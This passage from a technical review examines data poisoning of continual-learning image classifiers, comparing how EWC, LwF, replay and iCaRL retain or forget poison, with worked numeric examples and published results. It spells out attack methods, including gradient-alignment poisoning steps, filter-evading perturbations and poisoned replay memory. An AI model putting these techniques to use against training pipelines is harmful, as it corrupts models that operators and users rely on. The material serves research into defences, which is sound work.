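Under the fixed penalty, the poison fades quickly because each new task halves the influence of all earlier tasks, clean or poisoned. By the end of task 8, the poisoned task 3 contributes 1/64 of its optimum to the weight, and the clean task 2 contributes 1/128.

On clean data, this forgetting makes the learned weight noisier. Suppose each clean task's optimum differs from 0 by a random amount with a variance of 1. After eight clean tasks, the accumulating penalty has averaged eight such errors, so the learned weight has a variance of 1/8. With the fixed penalty, the variance settles at about 1/3, however many tasks follow.

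Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, proved a much more general result for linear regression in which all tasks share the same true weights. With the right accumulating penalty, the error is of the same order as when training on all the data at once. The disadvantage of a fixed penalty can be smaller when the data contain no noise. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, studied noiseless regression tasks in random order. An increasing penalty achieved the best possible worst-case rate, with a loss proportional to 1/*k* after *k* tasks. A fixed penalty, tuned in advance to the length of the sequence, came within a factor of log *k* of that rate.

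An operator can choose a rate of forgetting between these extremes. In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) multiplied the accumulated importances by a factor γ below 1 at each task, mainly to make room for new learning. With γ = ½, the example gives 5.71 after task 3, 2.67 after task 4 and 0.16 after task 8, almost the same as the fixed penalty. But γ applies equally to every earlier task, so an operator cannot use it to forget only the poisoned one.

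The result also depends on the version of EWC. One version keeps a separate penalty for each earlier task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. In the example, the weight is then 3.33 after task 3 and 0.83 after task 4, where it stays. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, explained that this version counts early tasks more than once, since the weights after task 2 already reflect the penalty from task 1. The weight drops quickly because the clean tasks 1 and 2 count extra, but it stops at 0.83 because every later penalty is centred there. With the accumulating penalty, the weight reaches 0.83 only at task 12 but keeps falling. Researchers who test EWC under attack should therefore state which version they used.

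### Removing the poison

If replay counted each past task as much as the current one, the model's weight would again be the average of every *b*, as with the accumulating penalty. So replay doesn't inherently recover better than a penalty. Its advantage is that it stores separate examples, which an operator can inspect and delete. If the operator finds the poison only after task 8, deleting it still brings the weight back to 0 at task 9.

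With one accumulated penalty, there is no such item to delete. If the operator discovers the poisoning after task 3 and removes that task's importance from the total, the penalty still pulls towards 3.33, the weight's current value. Task 4 then gives 2.22 instead of 2.5, which is only a small improvement. Restoring weights saved before task 3 would work, but the later the discovery, the more clean learning is lost.

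A partial exception is Huszár's method, which splits the single penalty into one per task, with corrected centres that avoid the double counting. For task 3, the corrected centre is three times the current weight minus the centres of the two earlier tasks: 3 × 3.33 − 0 − 0 = 10. This is the poisoned task's own optimum, so if the operator drops that task's penalty, the remaining ones pull towards 0. Huszár intended the method for revisiting old datasets, but it would also let an operator remove a poisoned task. It requires storing an extra centre and importance per weight for every task. In a neural network, the removal would be only approximate, because the calculations for later tasks start from poisoned weights.

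A clean memory is not enough for replay methods that also rely on the previous model. For old classes, iCaRL trains on stored examples with the previous network's outputs as targets. In the one-weight model, such an example has the loss ½(*w* − *v*)², the same as the penalty. With λ = 1, the weight therefore goes 5, 2.5, 1.25, even if every stored image is clean. Dark Experience Replay (DER) does better at first because its images from tasks 1 and 2 are stored with scores from before the attack. If it stored each task's scores at the end of that task, the weight would fall to 0.83 at task 4, but only to 0.56 by task 8, because the later images enter the buffer with slightly wrong scores.

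iCaRL's clean exemplars still limit the damage while the poisoned task is in progress. iCaRL did better than EWC when an attacker shifted the data in 10 of 100 tasks, and Hu and Duan credit the exemplars for this.

### Distillation compared with a weight penalty

Poisoned images affect LwF's protection differently from EWC's. Van de Ven and colleagues class EWC as parameter regularization, because it limits changes to weights, and LwF as functional regularization, because it limits changes to outputs. LwF compares outputs on inputs from the new task, so the comparison includes any poisoned images in that task.

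A linear model makes the difference explicit. If *x* is a list of input features, and *w* and *v* are now lists of weights, distillation with a squared error adds

(λ/2) · average over the new images of (*x* · (*w* − *v*))²

This also penalizes weight changes, but the new images determine how strongly it penalizes each one. In EWC, the old task's data set these strengths before the attack.

Suppose a network's score for "fox" is a weighted sum of an edge feature and an outline feature. In sharp photographs both features equal 1. In the attacker's blurred images the edge feature is 0.5 and the outline feature is still 1. If training raises the edge weight by 2 and lowers the outline weight by 1, the score on a blurred image changes by 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so distillation on these images adds nothing to the loss. The score on a sharp photograph changes by 2 − 1 = 1. If both weights have an importance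 of 1, EWC adds 2.5λ to the loss for the same change. A real network shares its weights between old and new classes, so learning the new classes could well change them in this way.

EWC has the opposite weakness, in that it penalizes harmless changes. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would leave the score on every sharp photograph unchanged, but EWC still penalizes both changes. This penalty makes new tasks harder to learn.

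The two kinds of protection also affect a network's features differently when the data is clean. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained networks on sequences of ImageNet photographs and tracked how the features of a fixed set of images from the first task changed. EWC nearly froze the features, but the network learned later tasks poorly. With LwF, the features drifted moderately. Replay kept the most accuracy on old tasks, while the features kept changing. When they added a penalty that held the first task's features in place during replay, accuracy on that task stayed stable, but the network did worse on new tasks.

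An EWC learner that rigid would probably learn little from poisoned data and later forget little of what it did learn. However, Si and Qin used an especially strong EWC penalty and told the network which task each image came from, so the contrast may be smaller in other settings.

A stronger pull towards the past can reduce some harms from poisoning while increasing others. In the one-weight model, raising the fixed λ from 1 to 3 lowers the weight after task 3 from 5 to 2.5 but raises the weight after task 8 from 0.16 to 0.59. Pawlak and colleagues found a different pattern with LwF, where stronger distillation increased the harm to past tasks and reduced the harm to future ones. One likely reason for the greater harm to past tasks is that more distillation on blurred images does little to preserve accuracy on sharp ones. Another is that strong distillation preserves more old accuracy in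 the clean run, so there is more accuracy to lose in the poisoned run.

### What freezing changes

Freezing is the limit of an increasingly strong penalty. As λ grows, *w* = (*b* + λ*v*)/(1 + λ) approaches *v*, and the effect of the new data shrinks to zero. Hu and Duan use this limit to describe rejecting a suspicious task altogether.

In the example, expandable DER's frozen extractors from tasks 1 and 2 stay at 0 during the attack. If the new extractor ends task 3 at 5, its row in the table would be 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. How much the classifier reduces its reliance on that extractor depends on whether the exemplars are clean.

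Schwarz and colleagues describe the same trade-off in Progressive Networks, an earlier design that adds a frozen column of layers for each task. Freezing prevents forgetting but also prevents later tasks from improving earlier ones, so later tasks cannot repair a poisoned extractor.

### Where real networks differ

In the one-weight model, clean and poisoned data affect the same weight, so fitting one better means fitting the other worse. A large network may be able to fit both. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty on changes to their predictions for old text. A model with spare capacity improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but a model that had trained on 17,000 words or word pieces per parameter was near its capacity and could improve at one language only by getting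 worse at the other.

Spare capacity may let a network learn a poisoned task while its stored examples keep the old tasks intact, but it may also let the poison survive later clean tasks. For example, a backdoor could survive if a second weight responds only to a pattern found in the poisoned images. Suppose the attack sets this weight to 10. Clean images don't contain the pattern, so they produce no gradient on the weight. It stays at 10 even if all the later data and the whole memory are clean, unless something else shrinks it.

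Clean stored examples can also lower accuracy on the poisoned task itself. In Pawlak and colleagues' six-task runs with all of task 4 blurred, final accuracy on that task fell from 61.7% to 45.5% with LwF. With plain replay from a buffer of 2,000 images, it fell from 42.9% to zero, although accuracy on the other tasks did not fall. The network was trained on sharp old images alongside blurred new ones, so it probably learned to use blur to identify the new classes. That cue was missing at test time, when the new classes' images were sharp.

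Where training ends also depends on where it started. The example assumes that each task trains to a single minimum, so replay with a clean memory erases the effect of the starting weights at once. Real training takes a limited number of steps. Zhao and colleagues proved that in linear regression, stopping early is equivalent to a suitable penalty on moving away from the previous weights, so replay that stops early acts as if it had such a penalty. With a step size of 0.1, each step on the example's replay loss removes a fifth of the remaining distance. A learner that took seven steps per task would reach about 4 after task 3 and, with a clean memory, would still be at about 0.8 after task 4, not at 0. In a deep network, which has many minima, even longer training might not remove the dependence on the starting point.

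Poison can also persist after it seems to have faded. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that models soon stopped producing learned rules that were missing from later training, but their internal representations of those rules decayed much more slowly, through accumulated noise in the weight updates. A penalty that pulls the weights towards their original values could preserve those representations, while ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could erase them sooner. A penalty centred on poisoned weights might likewise preserve hidden traces of an attack, although the rules in this study were not poison.

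Finally, a shift in the weights causes an error only if it is large enough to change the model's answer for a particular image, so the ranking of the rules depends on the image. Suppose the one-weight model recognises a certain fox photograph as long as *w* is below 4. With the accumulating penalty, the model never gets this photograph wrong, but with each of the other three rules it does so after task 3. For a second photograph, with a limit of 1.8, the accumulating penalty does worst, and the model gets the photograph wrong from task 3 to task 5. It recovers one task sooner with the fixed penalty, and at task 4 with either form of replay.

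Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) warned in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* that how much a network's parameters change can be a poor proxy for how much its computation changes, and proposed limiting changes in the outputs directly. *PLATE* (2026) supports this with a theorem that bounds the worst forgetting from a small update by how much the update can change the outputs on old inputs. Without stored examples, an operator cannot measure that change directly.

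## Damage to old tasks when no examples are stored

From 2022 on, several groups showed that an attacker can slightly alter a new task's images so that training on them makes a learner with no stored examples forget an old task of the attacker's choice, or all of them. These attackers could see the model or build a substitute for it. Pawlak and colleagues studied an attacker who can do neither and only blurs the images of one task, which still seriously damaged old tasks. A learner with 2,000 clean stored images kept its old tasks but could lose the blurred one completely.

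### Attacks calculated from the model

A crude way to make a network forget a task is to slip some of that task's images, with wrong labels, into a later one. When Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, added 10% of such images to the later tasks, an EWC learner's accuracy on its first task fell from 66.7% to 4.8%. But images of handwritten digits stand out in a delivery of clothing photographs. Li and Ditzler therefore looked for images that belong to the new task, carry correct labels and push the weights in the same direction:

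1. The attacker gives some old images wrong labels and computes the gradient of the loss on them, *g*_old. A training step based on this gradient damages the old task.
2. The attacker computes the gradient *g*_new on images from the new task with their correct labels.
3. The attacker changes the pixels of the new images slightly to increase the cosine similarity of the two gradients, *g*_new · *g*_old / (‖*g*_new‖ ‖*g*_old‖), and returns to step 2.

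The attacker may change each pixel by at most a tenth of the brightness range. The attacker needs the model's weights and the data from both the old and new tasks, but not EWC's importance values.

They tested EWC, online EWC (which keeps one accumulated penalty), and synaptic intelligence (SI), which resembles EWC but estimates the importance of weights during training. On a sequence of digits, clothing and Japanese characters, poisoning 15% of the second and third tasks lowered EWC's accuracy on the digits from 66.7% to 53.3%. Accuracy on the other two tasks changed by less than 1.5 points.

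On a sequence of rotated digits with 20% poison, accuracy on the first task fell by 14 points with SI, 10 with online EWC and 6 with ordinary EWC. Li and Ditzler suggest that ordinary EWC did better because it keeps separate importance values for each task. Separate penalties also give extra weight to early tasks, the double counting that Huszár described, and this may be part of the reason, since the attacker targeted the first task.

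A follow-up paper, *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023), also considered attackers who cannot see the victim model's weights. Such an attacker trains a substitute model on other data from the old task and uses it to calculate the poison. In the black-box version, the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture either. Liu and Ditzler also let the model train between rounds of pixel changes, so that the poison would work throughout training and not only at the start.

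The attacker poisoned 1% to 5% of the training data in the last two of five tasks. On rotated digits, 5% poison lowered SI's accuracy on the first task from 54.5% to 42.4% with full access and to 47.0% in the black-box version. EWC's accuracy fell by 7.5 points with full access and 3.6 in the black-box version. *PACOL* also worked on deep generative replay, a learner that trains on generated imitations of old images. When each task was a pair of digits, the black-box version lowered this learner's accuracy on the first pair from 87.1% to 63.7%. The attack was much weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where no version with 3% poison lowered first-task accuracy by more than about three points.

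Flipped labels did far more damage on the digits, leaving SI with 21.4%, but they were easier to find. In a test on images of zeros and ones, one simple outlier filter with its largest budget, 5%, caught 98.5% of the mislabelled images but only 7.8% of *PACOL*'s. If the budget is the share of images the filter may discard, its result against *PACOL* was barely better than the 5% that random picking would catch.

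Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, tried to damage one old task and spare all the others. They trained a second network to add noise to the new task's images. During this training, they simulated the victim's updates, rewarding noise that raised the loss on the chosen task and penalizing noise that changed the model's outputs on the other old tasks. This attacker needs the most access of all: the current model, the training data of every task and the penalty the learner uses.

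Han and colleagues poisoned the last of five tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in a different way. EWC's accuracy on the first task fell from 90.3% to 60.1%, while the other tasks lost about two points at most. Random noise lowered EWC's accuracy on the first task only to 86.6%. SI's accuracy on that task fell from 91.0% to 51.9% under attack. These losses are large, but guessing would score 10%, so the learners retained much of the task. When each task was a pair of digits, the attack lowered EWC's accuracy on the first pair by only five points, from a poor 43.2%, and accuracy on the other pairs changed unpredictably. Han and colleagues explain that digits share many strokes, so an attack on one pair inevitably affects the features that other pairs use.

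All these attackers need data from the old task. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, showed that the model itself can replace it. Their attacker has the model as it stands before the new task, plus the new task's data, and doesn't know which continual learning method the victim uses. The attacker first reconstructs stand-ins for the old images by adjusting pixels until the model assigns them to a chosen old class. Extra terms keep the images smooth and match their feature statistics to the averages stored in the network. The attacker then looks for noise δ that solves

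maximize L_old(*w*(δ)), where *w*(δ) minimizes L_new on the images *x* + δ

L_old is the loss on the reconstructed images. An exact solution would require tracing every pixel's effect through the victim's entire training, so the attacker simulates one training step at a time.

They tested five methods that penalize weight changes, including EWC, and told each model which task it was being tested on. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, poisoning the last task raised EWC's average forgetting of the first nine from 5.2 to 29.1 points. In a separate comparison, the reconstructed images worked as well as real ones, causing 28.8 points of forgetting against 28.2. But the poisoning also reduced accuracy on the new task from 68.3% to 25.5%, which an operator with clean validation images would notice. A cautious version of the attack, which also tries to preserve accuracy on the new task, left that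 accuracy at 42.2% and caused 24.7 points of forgetting.

Heavy corruption can do part of the damage even when the noise is random. The noise in these runs could change a pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, and random noise of that size raised EWC's forgetting to 12.2 points. For RWalk, another of the methods, random noise caused more forgetting than the version of *BrainWash* that ignores the new task (25.5 points against 21.6). With a limit of 10%, random noise had no effect on EWC, but *BrainWash* raised EWC's forgetting to 12.6 points.

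### One corrupted task

Pawlak and colleagues used standard image corruptions such as blur, noise and reduced contrast, each available at five levels of severity. Labels stay correct. They compared two main attacks:

- BASE applies one corruption to every class in the task.
- BAIT applies one corruption to half the classes and leaves the others clean, as bait for the classifier. The network can tell the two halves apart by the corruption and may learn less about what the images show.

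They poisoned the third of five two-class tasks on CIFAR-10 and the fourth of six tasks on CIFAR-100. They also split Tiny ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 200 classes, into a first task of 100 classes and five tasks of 20, and again poisoned the fourth task. They tested LwF, EWC and Learning without Memorizing (LwM), which adds to LwF's distillation a loss on which parts of the image the network attends to.

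The table gives the results for blur, averaged over five runs. Each change is measured at the end of the sequence, in percentage points relative to a clean run of the same learner. BASE is listed first and BAIT second. "Joint" means training on all classes at once. Entries marked ≈ are calculated from the total, which is the plain average over tasks.

| Data and learner | Clean total | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | Total |
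|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, joint | 93.1% | +0.7 / +0.4 | −93.5 / −47.4 | +0.7 / +0.3 | −18.2 / −9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LwF | 60.5% | −3.2 / −18.5 | −10.3 / −8.3 | +1.5 / −13.7 | −2.7 / −14.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LwM | 60.4% | −4.4 / −16.8 | −11.4 / −9.6 | +1.7 / −12.6 | −3.3 / −13.6 |
| CIFAR-10, EWC | 18.2% | +3.4 / −7.9 | −15.8 / −3.3 | +5.5 / +0.9 | +0.4 / −3.4 |
| CIFAR-100, joint | 68.1% | ≈+1.7 / ≈+0.8 | −70.3 / −35.3 | +0.6 / +0.1 | −10.7 / −5.5 |
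| CIFAR-100, LwF | 48.8% | ≈−13.3 / −7.1 | −16.2 / −17.4 | −1.1 / −7.4 | −9.7 / −8.9 |
| CIFAR-100, LwM | 49.3% | −13.0 / ≈−7.5 | ≈−15 / −17.1 | −0.7 / −8.0 | −9.3 / −9.3 |
| CIFAR-100, EWC | 33.9% | ≈+1.2 / +0.4 | −10.3 / −13.5 | +0.2 / −0.4 | −1.0 / −2.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, LwF | 41.3% | −10.5 / −5.5 | −24.0 / −13.4 | −7.3 / −3.9 | −11.6 / −6.2 |

In joint training, the poison damages only the classes that contain it, but with LwF and LwM the damage spreads to other classes. On CIFAR-100, BASE lowered LwF's accuracy on the earlier tasks from 30.6% to 17.3%, although none of those tasks contained corrupted images. LwM's results are close to LwF's throughout, probably because both distil on the new task's images, which the attacker controls.

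Later clean tasks did not repair this damage. On Tiny ImageNet, BASE left LwF 18.6 points below the clean run on earlier tasks right after the attack and 10.5 points below it at the end. The gap narrowed because the clean run also forgot earlier tasks, with its accuracy falling from 39.8% to 23.0%. The attacked learner had a little over half the clean run's accuracy both times.

BAIT also damages later tasks in many of these runs, although this attacker, unlike those in Kluss and Bunzel's work, isn't targeting them. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that the false cues BAIT introduces interfere with later learning more than a uniform blur does. They describe BAIT as the stronger attack, and it affected future tasks more than BASE across a range of corruptions on CIFAR-100. With blur, however, BAIT does far more damage on CIFAR-10, the two do about equal damage in total on CIFAR-100, and BASE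 does more damage on Tiny ImageNet in every column.

BAIT's effect on CIFAR-10 is probably related to task size. Each task has only two classes, so BAIT blurs one and leaves the other sharp. In the run that Pawlak and colleagues examined class by class, the final network almost never chose the blurred class for a test image and chose the sharp one far too often, including for images of other classes. A network that had learned to associate sharpness with that class would make this mistake, because all the test images are sharp. On CIFAR-100, five sharp classes share the cue, so sharpness is weaker evidence for any one of them.

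### Why EWC appears to lose so little

EWC had little accuracy to lose, so its totals hardly change in the table. Under BASE on CIFAR-10, its total rises. Its clean run on CIFAR-10 scored 18.2%, less than a network would score by classifying only the last two classes correctly. BAIT reduced its accuracy on the two earlier tasks from 11.6% to 3.7%, a loss of two thirds, while LwF lost less than a third of its accuracy on the same tasks.

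The gains under BASE occur because a network that associates the third task's classes with blur seldom predicts them for sharp images, so it misclassifies fewer images from the other classes. Joint training shows a smaller gain of the same kind.

On CIFAR-100, ordinary forgetting hid the damage. EWC's clean run scored 27.8% on the earlier tasks right after task 4, and one of the attacks lowered this by 12.6 points. By the end of the sequence, the clean run had fallen to about 17.8% and the attacked runs were level with it, so measuring only the final accuracy would miss the damage to the old tasks.

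### How much the attacker must corrupt

The attack works only if the attacker controls nearly all the images of the classes it corrupts. In BAIT on CIFAR-100, corrupting every image in half of task 4's classes means corrupting 5% of the full training set. When Pawlak and colleagues corrupted only 80% of those images, the attack was much weaker. The mildest blur had almost no effect on other tasks, but the share of images corrupted mattered more than how severely they were corrupted. Even milder corruption lowered accuracy when it covered at least 90% of a class's images, while the strongest corruption did little when it covered fewer.

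In CIFAR-100, 20% of a class is 100 images, which is apparently enough for the network to learn what sharp images of the class look like. An operator could probably weaken this attack by getting 20% of each class from a second supplier, though nobody seems to have tested this defence.

Mixing corruptions didn't help the attacker either. When the attacker spread five kinds over the classes instead of using one, LwF's total loss on CIFAR-100 fell from 9.7 to 8.3 points with every class corrupted, and from 8.9 to 5.6 with half of them corrupted. On Tiny ImageNet, corrupting every class with the mix caused a loss of 1.9 points, compared with 11.6 for blur alone.

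So the attacker without knowledge of the model pays for it in data. Liu and Ditzler needed at most 5% of a task, and Abbasi and colleagues also found substantial forgetting when they poisoned only a small part of the last task. A supplier who provides whole classes can afford to blur everything, and the blur is visible to anyone who looks. But the operator's validation images come from the same delivery, and on those the network's accuracy looked reasonable under every version of the attack. (Pawlak and colleagues also built a detector that examines how the network changes during a task.)

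The damage also depends on which task is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, poisoning the first of the five tasks did the most harm to the rest of the sequence, because the network never learned good features to build on. Few outside suppliers would have the chance to poison the first task.

### Whether a more stable learner is safer

Pawlak and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-100 with different values of λ, LwF's weight on distillation. As λ rose from 1 to 10, the drop on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1 points, and the drop on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4. The BAIT figures in the table are from λ = 10.

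They attribute this to plasticity, arguing that poison can do less damage to a model that changes less. This explanation fits the results on later tasks. But if lower plasticity reduced the risk in general, the drop on earlier tasks should also have shrunk, and instead it more than doubled.

The attack may cost a more stable learner more points on old tasks only because that learner has more accuracy to lose. The clean run at λ = 10 scored 30.6% on earlier tasks, and the attack removed 23% of that. The 3.1 points lost at λ = 1 would be the same share if the clean run there had scored 13.4%, which is plausible because LwF with weak distillation forgets a lot. A lower score would mean that stronger distillation reduced the proportional harm to old tasks. A much higher one would mean that it made them more vulnerable, probably because agreeing with the old model on blurred images does little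 to preserve accuracy on sharp ones.

Stronger distillation did protect the later tasks, and the same argument cannot explain the smaller loss there. At λ = 10, the attack removed 10.6% of the clean run's 69.7% accuracy. At λ = 1, it removed 12.6 points, which would be the same share only if the clean run had scored an impossible 119%.

Even a very large λ wouldn't make LwF immune to poisoning, because distillation doesn't hold the weights constant. Abbasi and colleagues found that raising λ in EWC weakened *BrainWash* slightly, but lowered the learner's overall accuracy so much that they rejected this as a defence.

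An LwF operator gains little from changing λ, because the setting mostly determines which tasks are damaged. Averaged over the three earlier and two later tasks, the loss was 6.9 points at λ = 1 and 7.2 points at λ = 10.

### The same attack on a learner with stored images

As a control, Pawlak and colleagues ran BASE and BAIT on a network that trains on each new task together with a buffer of 2,000 old images and has no other protection. Neither attack lowered accuracy on the earlier or later tasks by more than about 0.1 points. But on CIFAR-10, as on CIFAR-100, BASE lowered final accuracy on the poisoned task to 0%. Without poisoning, the network reached 74.8% on that CIFAR-10 task, and LwF still reached 39.9% under BASE.

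GDumb, a method that trains a fresh network on the buffer alone, showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on the poisoned task fell from 68.0% to 0.9%, and its accuracy on the other tasks did not fall.

The likely cause, again, is that a network with a buffer uses blur to distinguish the new classes from the sharp old ones it has stored. LwF sees no sharp images during a BASE attack, so it can't use blur this way and has to learn the shapes of the new classes from the blurred pictures.

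This is an inference that Pawlak and colleagues did not test directly, but their other results support it. Joint training mixes sharp and blurred classes too, and its accuracy on the blurred ones also fell to about 1% or less. Under BAIT, joint training and the buffer learner each lost roughly half their accuracy on the poisoned task, as they would if they failed on the blurred half of its classes and recognised the rest. LwF scored 45.5% on the poisoned CIFAR-100 task when all its classes were blurred, but only 28.7% when they carried five different corruptions, which create a contrast within the task that uniform blur does not.

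Blurring some of the old images during replay would test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, blur would stop being a useful cue, and accuracy on the poisoned task should rise well above zero.

Total accuracy shows how much the comparison between the two learners depends on the attack:

| Data and learner | Clean | BASE | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LwF | 60.5% | 57.8% | 46.0% |
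| CIFAR-10, buffer of 2,000 | 79.1% | 64.6% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LwF | 48.8% | 39.1% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-100, buffer of 2,000 | 47.4% | 40.6% | 43.7% |

Stored examples did not consistently make the learner more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the buffer learner lost more than LwF under BASE (14.5 points versus 2.7) but less under BAIT (7.8 versus 14.5). On CIFAR-100, it lost less under both attacks. It also scored higher than LwF in every attacked run, and on CIFAR-10 it scored higher under attack than LwF did without an attack.

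The 14.5-point drop in average accuracy comes from the poisoned task. Accuracy on that task, one of five, falls by 74.8 points, which lowers the average by about 15 points, and small gains on the other tasks offset the difference. The damage is severe but confined to one task, so it would lower the average less in a longer sequence. LwF's losses under BAIT, by contrast, spread over the whole sequence.

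Replay is thus safer here for the tasks the attacker didn't touch, but not for the poisoned task under BASE. An operator could easily miss this failure, because the old classes would pass a check against the buffer and the new classes would probably pass validation, since the validation images carry the same blur. The problem would appear only when users submitted sharp photographs of the new classes. If those classes were the reason for the update, an operator might prefer LwF's partial losses, at least under BASE.

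This control also gave the buffer an advantage that real operators may not have, because the attacker could poison only one task and every stored image was clean when the attack began. Pawlak and colleagues call this guarantee unrealistic and consider their setup less useful for testing learners with a memory. Their attacker also couldn't see the model, so the control doesn't show how well a clean buffer would protect the model against images calculated to exploit it. An attacker can also target the stored examples themselves, as *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* did.

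## Poison inside the stored examples or the replay generator

In Pawlak and colleagues' control experiment, the memory held only clean images when the attack began. Once a learner stores examples from a poisoned task, the poison becomes part of the replay data that protects old knowledge, and the learner trains on it again during every later task. A generator that imitates old data can also pass on poison, but may change it in the process.

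### How poison gets into the memory

Suppose an attacker supplies the fourth task of the six-task CIFAR-100 split, and the learner has room for 2,000 images, divided equally among the classes. The table shows how many of the stored images are poisoned. The last row adds ten more tasks of ten classes each, and the last column gives the average number of poisoned images when the learner picks images at random.

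| After task | Classes so far | Images per class | Poisoned, if all of task 4 is corrupted | Poisoned, if a tenth of each class is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 25 | 250 (12.5%) | 25 (1.25%) |
| 5 | 90 | 22 | 220 (11%) | 22 (1.1%) |
| 6 | 100 | 20 | 200 (10%) | 20 (1%) |
| 16 | 200 | 10 | 100 (5%) | 10 (0.5%) |

The poisoned share of the memory falls as new classes take up space, but this doesn't help the poisoned classes. If the attacker corrupted the whole task, every stored image of its ten classes is still poisoned after task 16, and the learner never trains on a clean one unless those classes return.

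Reservoir sampling gives almost the same averages here, because each class makes up an equal part of the stream. *Dual-Enhanced Coreset Selection with Class-wise Collaboration for Online Blurry Class* (2024) notes that a stored image's chance of being replaced gradually falls. An image in memory at the end of task 4 has an 80% chance of still being there after task 6. That chance would fall to 50% only if the stream doubled in length, which takes eight more tasks.

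An attacker who poisons only a few images can't count on any of them being stored. If 5 of a class's 500 images are poisoned and the learner keeps 25 at random, the chance that it keeps at least one poisoned image is about 23%. With 50 poisoned images, the chance is about 93%.

Herding, the selection rule in iCaRL, treats rare and common poison differently. Take a simplified class with one feature, in which every clean image has the value 0, every poisoned image has the value *d*, and a fraction *p* of the images are poisoned. The class average is *pd*. Herding adds its first poisoned image at the *k*th pick if that brings the average of the picks closer to *pd* than another clean image would:

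|*pd* − *d*/*k*| < *pd*, which means *k* > 1/(2*p*)

With 10% poison, herding picks poisoned images sixth and sixteenth, so 2 of the 25 exemplars are poisoned, close to the average of 2.5 under random selection. With 1% poison, the first poisoned image would be the 51st pick, so none enters the memory. Herding is therefore a weak filter against rare, unusual images.

The filter is probably weaker still in practice, because iCaRL chooses exemplars after training on the task, when the network has already learned to fit the poison. If the attacker labelled some wolves as foxes, training will have moved their features towards those of real foxes, and they may no longer look unusual. An attacker who can compute the features could also design poison that lies near the class average, so that herding would pick it early and delete it late.

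Research on accidental labelling errors also suggests that ordinary selection rules are poor at keeping bad examples out of the buffer. *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024) cites several studies in which existing sampling strategies brought no meaningful gains when labels were noisy. In *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (2021), Kim, Jeong and colleagues concluded that the purity of the buffer is crucial and built a separate filter to maintain it.

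### What stored poison does

How often the learner rehearses a stored image depends on how it mixes old and new data. iCaRL merges the memory with the new task, so each stored image comes up once per pass through the data. Other replay learners pair every batch of new images with an equally large batch from memory. In one pass through the 5,000 images of task 5, such a learner draws 5,000 times from 2,000 stored images, an average of 2.5 times per image. With 50 passes per task, a poisoned image that stays in memory appears 50 times during task 4 and about 250 more times during tasks 5 and 6.

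A smaller memory doesn't reduce this exposure. With 500 places, the learner stores a quarter as many poisoned images but rehearses each one four times as often. Either way, about 6% of the images it trains on during task 5 are poisoned. These figures assume that the learner draws evenly from its memory, but Sharshar and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attacker can also target the choice of which examples to replay.

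Two experiments corrupted only the memory, which separates the effect of poisoned memory from that of training on a poisoned task. In *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022) gave some images a random wrong label from the current task as they entered the buffer of DER++. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, final accuracy fell from 37.1% to 36.1%, 31.4% and 28.7% as the rate of wrong labels rose. The published table lists these rates as 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.25%, but the text defines them as probabilities, so they are probably 1%, 10% and 25%. In a buffer of 500 images, 0.25% would be about one image, which is very unlikely to lower accuracy by eight points.

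The scores that DER++ stored with these images came from training with the correct label. They may have limited the damage, because one part of the loss pulled towards the right answer while the other pulled towards the wrong one. An attacker who corrupts the task itself would also affect the scores.

Bonicelli and colleagues blame the damage on overfitting. The network trains on the stored images so often that it fits them very closely, including their errors. The researchers could guess which images from the first task were in memory by checking how stable the network's correct answer remained when they slightly altered each image. An attacker with access to the model's outputs might use the same test to find out which poisoned images the learner had stored.

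In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme attack that gave every stored record a random wrong label after each task. The attacker could write to the memory but had no access to the model. The learner classified network traffic records into eight classes, which arrived over four tasks, two classes per task. The attack reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%, about the same as the 0.52% of a learner with no protection. The results were almost the same whether the memory held 1% or 10% of each class.

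A memory of 1% was enough because, in class-incremental learning, the new data contain no examples of the old classes. The memory is the learner's only current source of information about those classes, so there are no correct labels to counteract the false ones.

The results reported by Ariffin and colleagues suggest that the attacked model could fit the latest task, although they conclude that it could not fit even that. The last two classes make up 0.52% of the test records, so a model that recognised only those would have almost exactly the accuracy they measured. The attacked model's average F1 score, which weights all classes equally and also counts false alarms, was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a model with perfect scores on two of the eight classes and zero on the rest. The experiment used a single random seed, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large collapse.

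In iCaRL, stored poison also shifts the class averages that the learner uses to classify. Suppose foxes have a feature value near 0 and wolves near 10, so the boundary is at 5. If 2 of the 25 fox exemplars are really wolves, the fox average rises to 0.8 and the boundary moves to 5.4. The boundary moves only half as far as the average, so a few false exemplars have little effect. Ten would move it to 7, and the learner would then label wolves with values below 7 as foxes.

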